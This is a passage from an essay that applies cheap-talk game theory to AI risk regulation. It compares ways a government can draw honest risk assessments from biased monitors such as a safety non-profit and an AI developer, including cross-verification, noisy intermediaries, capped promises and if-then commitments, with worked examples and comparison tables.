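Suppose the government chooses separate responses to loss of control, L, and cyberattacks, C. The non-profit wants 20 points more on L and 10 more on C. The developer wants 5 less on L and 20 less on C. The government asks the developer for the value of 2L + C and the non-profit for the value of L + 4C, and solves the two equations. Each question weights L and C in the ratio of the *other* monitor's biases, 2 to 1 for the non-profit and 1 to 4 for the developer.

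If the evidence is 60 on loss of control (L) and 40 on cyber (C), the honest answers are 160 and 220. The non-profit would like responses of 80 and 50. As long as the developer answers honestly, 2L + C stays at 160, so the non-profit can raise the response on L by 5 points only by lowering the response on C by 10. The responses would then be 65 and 30, and the non-profit's squared loss would be 15² + 20² = 625. If it answers honestly, the responses are 60 and 40, and its loss is 20² + 10² = 500. Lying by the same amount in the other direction also gives it a loss of 625. The developer faces the same kind of trade-off.

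The method fails if the two monitors' biases are in the same ratio. If the developer wanted 20 less on L and 10 less on C, the government would ask both monitors for 2L + C and have one equation for two unknowns.

Ambrus and Takahashi object that real scales have a minimum and a maximum. If the developer honestly answers 160 and the non-profit answers 20, the equations give a response of 89 on loss of control and −17 on cyber, and a negative response is impossible. The government must then choose another response that doesn't reward whichever monitor lied. In their own example, the analysts' combined advice on education and military spending can exceed the available budget.

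On a square scale like this one, full revelation is still possible if both monitors want more on every risk, because the government can respond to contradictory reports by doing nothing. It is impossible if one monitor wants over 50 points more on every risk and the other wants less on at least one. It remains possible with the biases in the example because the two biases, measured as distances, add up to 43 points, and any total up to half the square's diagonal, about 71 points, is small enough.

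Noise in the monitors' observations is the more serious objection. Ambrus and Takahashi require that almost identical observations lead to almost the same response. Under that requirement, with two risks and a scale with a smooth edge, a fully revealing equilibrium exists only if the monitors' biases point in exactly the same direction, however small the biases are.

But Ambrus and Takahashi also show that, under mild conditions, *some* information survives this requirement however large the biases, provided they aren't exactly opposed. A single monitor with a large bias may convey no information. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) cites a 2014 result by Ambrus and Lu that senders who observe the truth imperfectly can come arbitrarily close to revealing it if the range of possible states is large enough. That result helps less on a scale from 0 to 100, where a bias of 20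 points is a fifth of the range.

### Pairing a safety non-profit with a developer

These results suggest choosing two monitors that disagree about which risks matter most. A non-profit and a developer are less useful if they differ only in how much regulation they want. The government should also collect both assessments before either is published.

In practice, the developer holds most of the evidence, and a non-profit such as METR needs the developer's cooperation to see it. A monitor in that position might agree with the developer on a common figure, but all the results above assume that it doesn't.

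METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already follow the order in Krishna and Morgan's model, with the company speaking first. Krishna and Morgan find that a longer debate with rebuttals can get experts with opposing biases to reveal everything they know. A published reply from the company, followed by METR's answer, would therefore be useful. But if David Sacks is right that Anthropic gains from alarm, Anthropic and METR may be biased in the same direction, and METR's review may add little.

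The size of each bias matters too. If the non-profit leans 8 points towards alarm but the developer leans 16 towards reassurance, the "high" level in the three-level scheme shrinks to about one point wide. The typical miss returns to 16.2 points, no better than with the non-profit alone.

In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the decision maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite biases, and a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first or more so. The decision maker can also gain by committing to an "element of surprise".

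A government may be less worried about bias than about competence. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. Each wants only to be chosen. The judge has some rough information and rejects any claim that contradicts it. If both claims fit, she favours the more extreme one, so a safe claim has no advantage. The real expert then tells the truth. A ministry deciding which of two evaluators to keep funding could use such a rule, but only if the evaluators care more about the contract than about AI policy.

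### Why a garbled report can be more honest

An intermediary that only passed on or shortened the monitor's report would add nothing, because the monitor could have shortened it itself. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, show that a useful mediator has to add noise. They prove that when the government is free to ignore the advice, no mediator can do better than a scheme proposed by Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura.

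The monitor reports its evidence to the intermediary in confidence. If the monitor's bias is 0.08, the intermediary usually recommends a response of 8 when the evidence is below 7.2, 22.4 when it is between 7.2 and 37.6, and 68.8 when it is higher. In about three cases out of 400, the intermediary recommends 8 whatever the evidence.

The government knows the rule but can't tell which recommendations are random. Without the random ones, the evidence behind a recommendation for the lowest level would average 3.6. The few random cases raise that average to 8, so the government is willing to follow the recommendation. This makes honesty more attractive to a monitor with weak evidence. Suppose its evidence is 5, so it wants 13. In direct talk, it could get 0.7 by reporting the lowest level or 18 by reporting the next one. It would exaggerate, because 18 is closer to 13. With the intermediary,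 honesty gets it 8 and exaggeration gets it 22.4, so it tells the truth.

We can check how much this gains. Let R be the residual error, ℓ₀ the loss of a monitor with evidence of 0, and y(x) the average response when the evidence is x. If the monitor reports honestly, its loss must change with the evidence at the rate 2(x + b − y(x)). Its average loss is also R + b², as in direct talk, so

R + b² = ℓ₀ + 2∫(1 − x)(x + b − y(x)) dx

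with the integral running from 0 to 1. The government responds at its best estimate, so y(x) averages 1/2 and x·y(x) averages 1/3 − R. The right-hand side then becomes ℓ₀ + b − 2R, and

R = [b(1 − b) + ℓ₀] / 3

The loss ℓ₀ can't be negative, so the residual error is at least b(1 − b)/3, the bound that Goltsman and colleagues prove. An arrangement reaches this bound only if a monitor with no evidence of danger gets exactly the response it wants. The noisy scheme meets this condition, since such a monitor wants a response of 8 and gets 8.

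With b = 0.08, the bound is 0.0245, compared with 0.0263 for direct talk. The typical miss falls only from 16.2 points to 15.7. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that at certain biases, including 0.125 and about 0.056, direct talk is as good as the best mediator.

The intermediary matters more when the bias exceeds 0.25, because a single direct announcement then conveys nothing. With a bias of 0.3, the intermediary can recommend 30 at random about 13 per cent of the time, whatever the evidence, and otherwise recommend 30 for evidence below 13 and 57 for anything higher. This reduces the typical miss only slightly, from 28.9 points under silence to 26.5. No intermediary can help once the bias reaches 0.5.

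A longer conversation can sometimes replace the intermediary. Goltsman and colleagues describe a two-round version that Krishna and Morgan published in 2004. With a bias of 0.08, the monitor first says whether its evidence is above or below 16. At the same time, the two sides hold a lottery that neither can rig, for example by each naming a number and using the sum. If the evidence is below 16, the government responds at 8. If it is above, the lottery has about a one-in-five chance of ending the talks, in which case the government responds at 58. Otherwise the monitor also says whether the evidence is below or above 42, and the government responds at 29 or 71 respectively.

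The risk of a breakdown keeps the monitor honest. With evidence of 15, it wants 23 and would claim "above 16" to get 29, but it won't risk getting 58. The typical miss is again 15.7 points. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a conversation of limited length can match the best mediator for biases up to 0.125, but not for biases between 0.125 and 0.5. One-shot announcements become useless at a bias of 0.25, while longer conversations can still convey something up to about 0.35.

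Governments would probably find the noise hard to accept. In the first example, almost one in ten recommendations of 8 is random. Some of those would coincide with a real emergency, and a minister could hardly defend having followed one. The intermediary also has to hide the original report from the government, which is the opposite of what a body like Britain's AI Security Institute is for. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) finds that a mediator can't benefit either side if the decision maker has only two actions, so one wouldn't help a government that can only allow or forbid a training run.

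The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) mentions a different kind of concealment. If the decision maker can interpret the expert's observations but the expert can't, the expert may reveal everything. A government could try this by giving an evaluator coded tasks that hide which results point to danger, though a capable evaluator would often guess which ones do.

### A promise to follow the monitor

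The government can do much better if it promises to accept the monitor's recommendation up to a cap, k. The monitor then asks for exactly what it wants, x + b, until it reaches the cap. Below the cap, the government's response is too strong by b every time. At the cap, the response stays at k while the evidence rises from k − b to 1. The government's average loss is

b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³] / 3

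Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate b² − (1 − k)², which is zero when k = 1 − b. With the best cap, the loss is

b² − 4b³/3

For b = 0.04, the cap is 96 and the loss is about 0.0015, compared with 0.0132 in direct talk. The typical miss falls from 11.5 points to 3.9. The cap itself contributes little, because letting the monitor choose without one would give a loss of 0.0016.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no other binding rule, even a randomized one, does better for the government on average. They call this arrangement arbitration, since a third party could also enforce it. The next table compares the audience's loss under the three arrangements, using the formulas that Jain and Roy present together.

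| Bias (b) | Direct talk | Best intermediary | Promise with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0015 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0057 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |

If the monitor is biased towards reassurance, the government should set a minimum response instead of a maximum. For example, if a developer has a bias of 16 points towards reassurance, the government should let the developer choose any response of 16 or more. This resembles a law that sets minimum safeguards and leaves the rest to the company.

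The choice of arrangement also affects what else the government should publish. In Jain and Roy's model, a public study can reveal how much the two sides' preferences differ. Their example is a regional manager who wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. Similarly, a developer might want much weaker rules than the government does when a competitor is close behind. Jain and Roy find that the decision maker should fully reveal the size of the conflict if it uses a mediator. If the two sides talk directly, an imprecise report is often best. If the decision maker uses a cap, it should reveal nothing unless the conflict may be large.

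### If-then commitments

AI developers and governments already discuss promises of this general form. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if an AI system shows a certain capability, a certain response will follow. Karnofsky's tripwires are an example.

The theory suggests that such a commitment must give the monitor some of what it wants. In the earlier example with a pause of up to 50 weeks, the government would choose 20 weeks on a particular file and the safety non-profit 24. If the government promises to impose whatever pause it thinks right for the evidence the non-profit reports, the non-profit will exaggerate until it gets 24 weeks, and the promise achieves nothing. The non-profit will report honestly only if the government promises 24 weeks for that evidence. With this four-week bias, the best promise is to accept any pause the non-profit asks for, up to 46 weeks.

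A commitment with a single trigger may not need a binding promise to be credible, because a biased monitor is easier to believe when there are few possible responses. If the only options were no pause and the full 50-week pause, the government would follow the non-profit's recommendation even without a binding promise, though the promise would still help everyone prepare.

Most existing commitments also let the company that made them decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. To get the gain in the table, the company would have to let an outside evaluator decide this and accept the result.

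### Why a government may not keep its promise

Each time the monitor asks for 44, the government can work out that the evidence is 40, and it would rather respond at 40. It gains 0.0016 by breaking its promise once. If the monitor then stops trusting it and the two go back to direct talk, the government loses about 0.0117 on every later announcement, roughly seven times what it gained. A government that expects even one more announcement, and cares about the outcome, should therefore keep its promise.

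Ministers may not care enough about later announcements to keep the promise. An election could come before the next one, and a new government may feel free to ignore its predecessor's promise. A pause also hurts companies and voters now, while the benefit of a trusted monitor comes later. The temptation to break the promise grows with the bias. At a bias of 0.08, the loss on each later announcement is only about three times the gain from breaking the promise.

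The threat to stop trusting each other is also less credible than it looks, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision maker who meet repeatedly and can always agree to start afresh. They show that the decision maker can't get close to its ideal outcome, in which the adviser tells the truth and the decision maker acts on it purely in its own interest. A compromise can survive, however. When the bias is constant, the adviser tells the truth and the decision maker chooses a response between the two sides' preferred ones, somewhat closer to its own. With evidence of 40 and a bias of 4 points, the response would be above 40 but below 42.

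So a partial concession may last longer than a promise to obey the monitor completely. But Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that both sides eventually learn the truth, which may never happen with AI risk.

A law would make the promise harder to break. Jain and Roy compare the cap to a fiscal rule that limits a spending agency's budget. Parliament could similarly let a regulator order pauses up to a fixed length, so that ministers would need new legislation to overrule it. Parliament would have to accept in advance that the regulator's pauses would usually be somewhat longer than ministers wanted.

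### The arrangements ranked

The last table uses a bias of 8 points for each monitor, except in the row with two risks, where the method works for biases of different sizes. The first two arrangements could help the most, but they depend on exact observation. A designer who can't rely on that should consider the cap first if the government can bind itself, and the low-or-high questions if it can't.

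| Arrangement | Typical miss, in points | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Two monitors send sealed figures about one risk | 0 | Both see the evidence exactly and make no deal, and the government responds as the equilibrium requires when they disagree |
| Two monitors answer combined questions about two risks | 0 | As above, and their biases across the risks are in different ratios |
| Government follows one monitor up to a cap of 92 | 7.6 | The government keeps its promise although most responses are stronger than it wants |
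| Opposed monitors each vouch for one end of the scale | 12.5 | Both see roughly the same evidence, have biases of similar size and make no deal |
| Neutral intermediary adds noise | 15.7 | The intermediary keeps the report secret, and the government accepts some random advice |
| Two rounds of talk with a lottery | 15.7 | Neither side can rig the lottery, and the government ends the talks when it says so |
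| Second monitor with the same bias speaks after the first | 16.2 | Nothing further, but there is no gain |
| One monitor talks directly | 16.2 | Both sides know the bias and have learned what the levels mean |
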